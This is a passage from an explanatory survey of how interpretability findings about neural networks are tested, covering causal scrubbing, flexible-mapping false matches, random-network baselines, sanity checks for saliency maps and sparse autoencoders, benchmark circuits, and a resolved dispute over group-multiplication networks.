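Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the model may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, and assign each input to the algorithm that fits it. They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, where single algorithms achieved perfect IIA on at most half of the inputs and combinations on as many as 88%. Grouping inputs this way is more informative than reporting an average, but they chose the groups by looking at which swaps worked, so good scores within a group are partly guaranteed.

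*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a similar method that sorts inputs into groups within which activations can be swapped successfully, then, as a safeguard, trains a classifier to recognise an input's group. If the classifier works on new inputs, researchers can use it to predict where the algorithm will hold before running the swaps.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, changes everything that should not matter if the network runs the proposed algorithm, then measures how much worse the network performs. An interchange intervention instead changes the variable that should matter.

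Suppose the hypothesis about the adding network is that L stores x + y, a second location stores z, and the output depends on nothing else. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis implies that L's activation matters only because it represents the sum 3. The researcher can therefore replace it with L's activation from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (2, 1, 9). The second location's activation can come from any input that ends in 3, such as (8, 6, 3), and all other activations come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6. If L actually stores y + z, it now holds 10 instead of 5, and the output will probably be wrong.

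The researcher repeats this over many inputs and rescales the average loss as for a faithfulness score, so that 0% is the loss with random answers and 100% is the normal loss. If the loss is 2.1 with random answers, 0.1 normally, and 0.5 after scrubbing, the hypothesis preserves 80% of the performance.

Scrubbing is good at rejecting hypotheses that leave out a part the network relies on, because that part receives an irrelevant activation and performance falls. It does poorly with hypotheses that include unnecessary detail. If someone claimed that L's activation depends on the exact values of x and y, the researcher could replace it only with activations from inputs that begin with 1 and 2. The network would pass this easier test even if L stored only the sum. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters would allow no replacements, so it could not fail. The effects of helpful and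 harmful parts can also cancel out, as in faithfulness scores.

The two methods therefore catch different mistakes. Swapping x without y in an interchange intervention would show that the claim about exact values is wrong, and scrubbing would reveal a neglected part that a swap at L did not change.

### A mapping for any algorithm

DAS looks only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other mappings too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction the test becomes empty. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

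- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The team proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

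The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. After a swap, S comes from (4, 5, 7) and the algorithm's other variables come from (1, 2, 3), a combination of values that need not arise from any real input. The mapping has to translate this combination back into activations, and an unrestricted mapping can use any activations, including ones that make the network output 12. Another mapping could do the same for an algorithm that requires 13. Both algorithms would match the network because of the mapping, so the match reveals nothing about how the network adds.

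The theorem shows that such mappings exist, but not that anyone could find them. The team therefore trained mappings of increasing complexity, using small reversible neural networks in place of rotations. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the variables had seemed harder to find in later layers with rotations. With the more powerful mappings, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, the most complex mapping still reached an IIA of more than 80%.

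The results for language models were more extreme. For the indirect-object task, the team used an algorithm with a single yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". They matched it with 100% IIA to untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it has no mechanism for doing the task that the algorithm could describe.

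For one algorithm, which first copied the first object and then compared everything in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of mapping. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because the mapping was too small, not because the information was missing. Still, a flexible mapping can fail in practice.

Lin and Liu list the assumption, rarely stated in studies using DAS, that the search finds genuine matches and not statistical artefacts. The untrained models show that this assumption can fail badly. Even genuine matches need not be unique, since Méloux and colleagues matched several algorithms to the same small network.

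### Restricting the mapping

An obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the experiments on Pythia, scores with rotations roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to a perfect match only when training was complete. We would hope to see this if the test measured something the model had learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found cases in which a rotation scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task by itself.

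Restricting the mapping to linear ones also assumes something researchers would like to investigate, which is how the network represents its variables. If a network represents a variable non-linearly, a linear test will miss it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but they mention small networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear ways.

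*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for linearity by showing that linear mappings can also produce false matches. It starts from a model with one direction that separates inputs and an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose the value along direction g is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and has no effect on verbs. A separate direction, n, makes the next verb plural when the value along it is positive. That value is −0.5 for both sentences because both subjects are singular. If a researcher copies the value along the direction halfway between g and n from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's values along g and n both go up by 1. His value along n is now 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

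This resembles the three-neuron illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, except that the direction that changes the output need not be dormant. The model uses n all the time, but not in response to gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear mapping can join two such directions whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender effect in Pythia-1b, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

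Nobody would propose that algorithm, and the model's ordinary behaviour refutes it, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". The second case is more worrying because researchers had taken the hypothesis seriously. The hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers stores the carried 1 in a separate variable. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping seemed to find one.

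Two checks suggest that the match was spurious. When the team ablated the two dimensions the mapping had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The team acknowledges that self-repair could explain some of this. The second check is harder to explain away. The same kind of mapping could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, so its success with ten is weak evidence that the model uses a carry in that way. The model could still represent a carry variable non-linearly.

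The team also plotted how the answer changes across the two dimensions. For a genuine variable (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), the unmodified inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. For the false matches, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the answers changed along the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how swaps can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Looking for such states is a less reliable check, because a false match can also land in a state that is normal for some other input.

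### Counting complexity and testing predictions

Another reply is to allow complex mappings but count their complexity against the explanation. For the largest Pythia model, a mapping with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, while mappings with one or two layers did so only later in training. The complexity of the simplest mapping that works could therefore measure how directly the model represents the variable. A researcher could also fit the same type of mapping to an untrained copy of the model and credit the explanation only for the trained model's improvement over that copy.

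Researchers have not agreed on how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Those who use probes faced the same question, because a powerful probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the activations. They proposed measuring how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the information needed to describe it. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the question.

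The usual test on new swaps is too weak, though it seems simpler. The mappings that fitted untrained models had passed it, since the team calculated IIA on pairs held out from training. These mappings failed when the new sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A useful test therefore needs examples that differ from the training examples in some way the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

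Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They accept the conclusion in a minimal sense, since researchers can use a complicated mapping to control the network as if it ran the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains its behaviour, because an explanation should also help people predict what the network will do on inputs they have not tried.

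They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes have the same relationship, matching or different, as two faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. If it doesn't, "sameness" was the wrong name for what the child had represented. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a similar test of language models by Huang and colleagues. The variables that Huang's team found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes.

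## Checking the method on networks where the answer is known

A test can expose a wrong explanation only if its result would have been different without the proposed mechanism. The search for algorithms in untrained Pythia models did not meet this condition, because it found them even though the models could not do the task. Vilas and colleagues recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which would very probably show a hypothesis to be false if it were false. They also want researchers to ask how likely their methods are to reveal that a mechanism is absent.

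Suppose a method reports a sentiment circuit in 95% of the networks that have one and in 90% of the networks that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the circuit exists by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence. If the false positive rate were 5% instead of 90%, a positive result would multiply the odds by 19. Researchers can't learn this rate if they only study networks in which they expect to find something. They need networks that lack the circuit to estimate it, and networks whose design they already know to check the details of an explanation.

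### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. This happened because a scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately but left out the correction for running so many tests. If researchers test 10,000 volumes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass.

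*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared its activations with whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe did better than guessing. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. Effects that are too large to be luck, but just as large in an untrained network, are harder to deal with.

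Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. An interpretability method turns a limited sample of prompts and interventions into a circuit or a set of features, much as a pollster turns interviews into a forecast. The result therefore needs an error bar and a null hypothesis to beat. The simplest null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would score just as well. To test it, researchers apply the same method to B random copies of the network and calculate

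p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number of copies can meet the usual threshold.

One objection is that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. They exempt exploratory work, which only has to produce hypotheses. That seems reasonable if researchers present the results as hypotheses, but Räuker and colleagues complained that they often do not.

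### What a probe can read from an untrained network

High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a model has learned to recognise sentiment. Suppose a probe can tell positive from negative reviews with 85% accuracy from a model's activations, when guessing would give 50%, but the same kind of probe gets 80% on an untrained copy. This can happen because the copy still turns each word into its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the difference between "terrible" and "wonderful". The probe can then learn which words go with which label.

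The model's training accounts for at most the remaining five points, and even those could be due to chance. If three of 20 untrained copies reach 85% or more, p is 4/21, or about 0.19.

Méloux and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They trained probes on every layer of the trained BERT and of 100 random copies. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Their scores did trend upward in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

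A third experiment tested whether a model represents geography. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. Méloux and colleagues repeated this on Pythia-160m and on copies that kept its trained word vectors but had random layers after them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. It did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

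A fully random copy of the network shows how well a probe can do when nothing in the network has been trained. Comparing the trained network with a copy that keeps the trained word vectors but has random later layers shows how much the later layers add. A researcher who uses only the fully random copy could credit those layers with something the word vectors supplied.

### Heat maps and dictionaries of features

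Researchers first ran into this problem with pixel heat maps for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. A classifier with random weights can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explains how it did should change.

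Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the score for a class, changed when layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values to give sharper pictures, stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network. Some other methods gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps, but the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer. A person judging the maps by eye could easily miss this loss.

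In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the network's answer.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the first of these tests to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version used the model's weights from before training, and others used random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token appeared again.

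They sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each from the passages that activated it. The language model then used only the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the entry. The score is the probability that a correct highlight ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained one. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

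The entries themselves were different. One entry from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Such an entry is easy to explain, but it describes a word and not an idea. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens by calculating its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the activation that falls on a given token. The entropy H is 0 for an entry that responds to a single token, 1 for an entry split evenly between two, and 3 for one split evenly among eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in the random ones it tended to stay low. The trained models also had entries that responded to many tokens and were easy to explain. Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract an entry is, but it is a more severe test than the explanation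 score because random networks can fail it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random and trained only the rest. In another, they let the directions move, but only within a set distance of their random starting points. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted versions came close to fully trained autoencoders:

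| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a single entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a place without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the versions that did best were only partly random. The rule that kept directions near their starting points required each direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction can still learn a lot within that limit.

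When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In one design, the autoencoder reconstructed 58% of the variation in activations, down from 85%. The learned directions therefore contribute something. But completely fixed directions matched the trained ones at reading a concept from a single entry, with a score of 0.70. A good score on that test is little evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features, because with more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

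### Structure that survives random weights

These comparisons treat a random network as one with nothing to find, which is not quite true. Text is already sparse, in the sense that any one word or topic is absent from most passages. If an input x is a combination of a few features z, so that x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still present, but they point in new directions. Real layers do more than one multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs also preserved this structure, and sometimes made their inputs look sparser. An autoencoder that finds features for single words in a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly, but those features are not evidence of what training produced.

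In other tasks, the inputs alone account for less of the structure that sparse autoencoders find. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way words are.

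Yona and Greenfeld made a similar defence of heat maps in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and then a good method would produce similar maps for both networks. The similarity would come from the task, so it couldn't be used to judge the method.

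To avoid this, they designed tasks on which the right maps should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, which included the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to a random one. It therefore passed the test it had failed in the earlier study. Plain gradients also passed.

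Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method can't explain a model if its output doesn't depend on the model. They show that the output of guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. This is a minimal requirement, and meeting it doesn't make the maps for the original bird photographs any more informative. If a trained network and a random one get the same score, the score is no evidence of learned computation in that case, but the method may still work on a task where the two networks should give different answers.

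### A chip, compiled programs and built-in circuits

Testing a method on random networks can reveal false alarms, but not whether the method gets the details of a real mechanism right. Jonas and Kording could check this with their microprocessor. They simulated the chip running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game, and a researcher could easily mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

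Other methods had similar trouble:

- A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the researchers examined was directly involved in setting it.
- A method for inferring which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
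- A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors with a few signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can write prompts that need only one operation, as in the indirect-object task. However, a chip is very different from a neural network, so a method's performance on one is only a loose guide to its performance on the other.

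A closer comparison uses transformers built to run a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates readable code into a transformer's weights. Shi and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both used such compiled models. The Tracr paper acknowledges that these models are unrealistic and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, which makes them a much easier test for a search method.

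Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make such models more realistic by training an ordinary transformer to respond to interchange interventions as a known algorithm would. In earlier training of this kind, parts of the network that researchers had not assigned to any step could still perform some of the computation. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those parts during training and penalised any change in the answer. They produced 86 small models, including one with a simplified indirect-object circuit. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained model.

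They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models, scoring each by how well it separated connections in the true circuit from the others:

| Method | How it judges importance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and measures the effect | Joint best |
| EAP-IG | Estimates effects from the slope of the output at several points | Joint best |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Learns which connections to keep | Close third |
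| Subnetwork probing, whole parts | Learns which heads and MLPs to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| EAP | Estimates effects from the slope at one point | Poor |

An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits researchers had found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. Nobody knew whether those circuits were correct, so a method could score lower because the reference circuit was wrong. The ranking varied between models, and on one of them every method except EAP beat ACDC.

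Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small models will not work on large ones. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. EAP may have done badly because gradients in the benchmark models were unusually small, possibly as a result of training the models until they matched the algorithm perfectly. A method could therefore fail because of how the researchers built the models. Success may not carry over to language models either, since a language model does many things with the same parts and each benchmark model runs only one algorithm.

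Even in these networks, the supposedly known circuit is not completely certain, because parts outside it also affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them. It is hard to tighten control over what a network learns without making its training less like that of the models researchers want to understand. EAP-IG also did well in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which used normally trained models but had no known circuits for most of them. The two benchmarks have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

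The InterpBench models have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%.

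When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about two thirds of the variation. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. It is harder to say how often this happens in language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and 20 active features are a lot to fit into 100 dimensions.

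### Running the analysis again

Repeating an analysis is a weaker check than comparing its result with a known answer, but researchers can do it on any network. They can draw a new sample of prompts, change a setting that should not matter, or start training from a different random point. Suppose a search finds 100 important connections with each of two samples of prompts, and only 60 appear in both sets. The overlap is then 60 of the 140 distinct connections, or 43%. A researcher who ran only the first search would have reported 40 connections that the second did not find.

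Méloux and colleagues studied this kind of variation in EAP-IG, one of the two best methods on InterpBench. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that minor experimental choices can change the circuit a search returns. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Similarly, separate teams of brain researchers analysed the same scans to answer the same question and got different results.

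Researchers can run the search many times on resampled prompts and report how often each connection appears. Méloux and colleagues point out that this need not take much extra computation, because researchers can reuse saved activations. A connection that appears in 98 of 100 runs deserves more confidence than one that appears in 55, but a single published circuit would show both in the same way.

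Circuits that differ between runs may all be correct. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, one run may find the first head and another the second, and both findings will be real. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a result is right, either. Guided backpropagation would easily have passed a test of repeatability, since its maps of a bird stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the whole network.

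## Choosing between rival explanations

Several circuits for the same behaviour can pass the same tests. Researchers then have to work out whether these are rival explanations and, if so, which one is right. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations, calling a behaviour's explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They know of no earlier work on circuits that explicitly assumes there is only one explanation, but many papers seem to take this for granted, since they write about "the circuit" for a task.

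### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. For a network that adds three numbers, "it adds x and y, then adds z" is more detailed than "it adds the three numbers", and both can be true. "It adds y and z, then adds x" is as detailed as the first explanation, but if the network does the sum only once, they can't both be true, because the intermediate result is x + y in one and y + z in the other.

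Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The rule about different places is too strict for networks that store redundant copies of a value. If two researchers find x + y in different groups of neurons, they disagree only if one of them also claims that no other group stores it.

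### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested identifiability on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a network has to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, it could compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then check that both hold. An explanation has to specify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

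For where-then-what, the researchers listed every possible circuit, tested each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, using a threshold to decide when a neuron counts as "on". For what-then-where, they tested two candidate algorithms and required perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

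| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Is the circuit unique? | No, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly |
| Does each circuit have one interpretation? | No, the average was 535.8 |
| Is the algorithm unique? | No, both candidates matched perfectly |
| Does each algorithm have one location? | No, the two had 159 perfect mappings between them |

The where-then-what search alone produced 45,543 interpreted circuits, but many of these interpretations differ less than the total suggests. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Half of them label a certain neuron "not both inputs are 1", and the other half label it "neither input is 1". The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The listed interpretations apply different thresholds to this activation, and a low threshold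 gives "not both" while a high one gives "neither". Each label captures only part of how the activation depends on the number of inputs that are 1.

Other interpretations in the list differ only in situations that never arise. Let P and Q be the two neurons that feed the output. In one interpretation the output is "not P", and in another it is "Q and not P". These give different answers only when P and Q are both off, which no input causes. A researcher could test which is right by forcing both neurons off and looking at the output.

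Some of the algorithms are rewordings of others. Two of the formulas that matched the second network were "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They are logically equivalent step by step, and they use the same neurons with "on" and "off" exchanged. The counts therefore overstate the number of different mechanisms. They still show that the criteria leave a great deal undecided, even when a candidate meets them perfectly.

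Larger networks had more rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training to a lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several matching explanations.

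By contrast, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have fewer spare parts for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. Any of these can be combined with the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many working circuits. This is weaker evidence about large networks than it seems, because the layers they searched had only three neurons each, as in the XOR network.

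### Two accounts of the same group networks

Researchers have also disagreed about real results. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. With this way of combining them, the rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements, a and b, and output their combination, ab.

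Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(a) to every rearrangement a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab.

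They compared the network's output scores with those this formula predicts and extracted the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons' activations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They proposed that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the fifth object to first place. In their example, a neuron helps determine whether the combination of two rearrangements belongs to that set. The first rearrangement moves the fifth object to place i, and the second moves the object in place j to first place. The combination is in the set only if i = j.

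The neuron adds one number for i and one for j:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if this is i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if this is j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If i and j are both 2, the sum is 0 and the neuron stays off. If i is 2 and j is 1, the sum is 2, so the neuron switches on and rules the set out. If i is 2 and j is 4, the sum is −4 and the neuron stays off even though the combination isn't in the set. The network therefore needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With enough neurons for different sets, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

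Stander and colleagues found that almost all neurons had this kind of pattern. Chughtai and colleagues had taken the network's output scores as evidence of matrix multiplication, but Stander and colleagues argued that the pattern could also produce those scores, because two rearrangements that share more cosets would get a higher score. Apart from one simple case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices.

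They then intervened on the networks and got the results they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The average accuracies were nevertheless very similar:

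| Intervention | Rearrangements | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the vectors for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's vectors | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' function with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues gave special weight to the last intervention because it also reduced the network's prediction loss, which the matrix account did not predict. But the loss also fell in the networks without cosets. Different results from these interventions could have counted against the coset account, but the actual results were weak evidence for it.

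### How a proof separated the accounts

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. For one common choice of four-dimensional matrices, there are five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices only exchange with one another. Each neuron is associated with two of these vectors. One input moves the first vector to a vector p from the same five, and the other input moves the second vector to a vector q. The neuron's activation is

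ReLU(a·p − a·q)

Here, *a* is a direction that all the neurons in the circuit share, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron's response is a combination of the entries of one kind of matrix. Stander and colleagues were right that the response is the same across a coset, because every rearrangement in the coset moves the starting vector to the same place. Neither team fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why the networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

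To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. The method works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the best wrong answer's.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

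If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the proof covers that input. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't cover the input, even if the real network answers correctly. A vague explanation gives a poor guarantee because the proof must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

Across 100 trained networks, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 0% under the coset account and averaged 50.4% under the new account. Testing every input showed that the true accuracy was 100%, but took about three times as long. The new account gave a guarantee close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 lacked the proposed structure. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

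The proofs therefore distinguished two explanations that the interventions had not. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the 0% guarantee for cosets does not refute that explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic in translating it from an informal account into a proof. A high guarantee is much harder to get by accident. From the proofs, Wu and colleagues also learned where their own account failed, even though all 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams had described.

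In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for continuous public review of interpretability findings, since both original papers had passed peer review. They attribute the conflict partly to inconsistent methods, which can't be the whole explanation because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier set-up. The teams mostly saw different parts of the same structure, and each proposed an algorithm based on the part it saw.

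### The clock and the pizza

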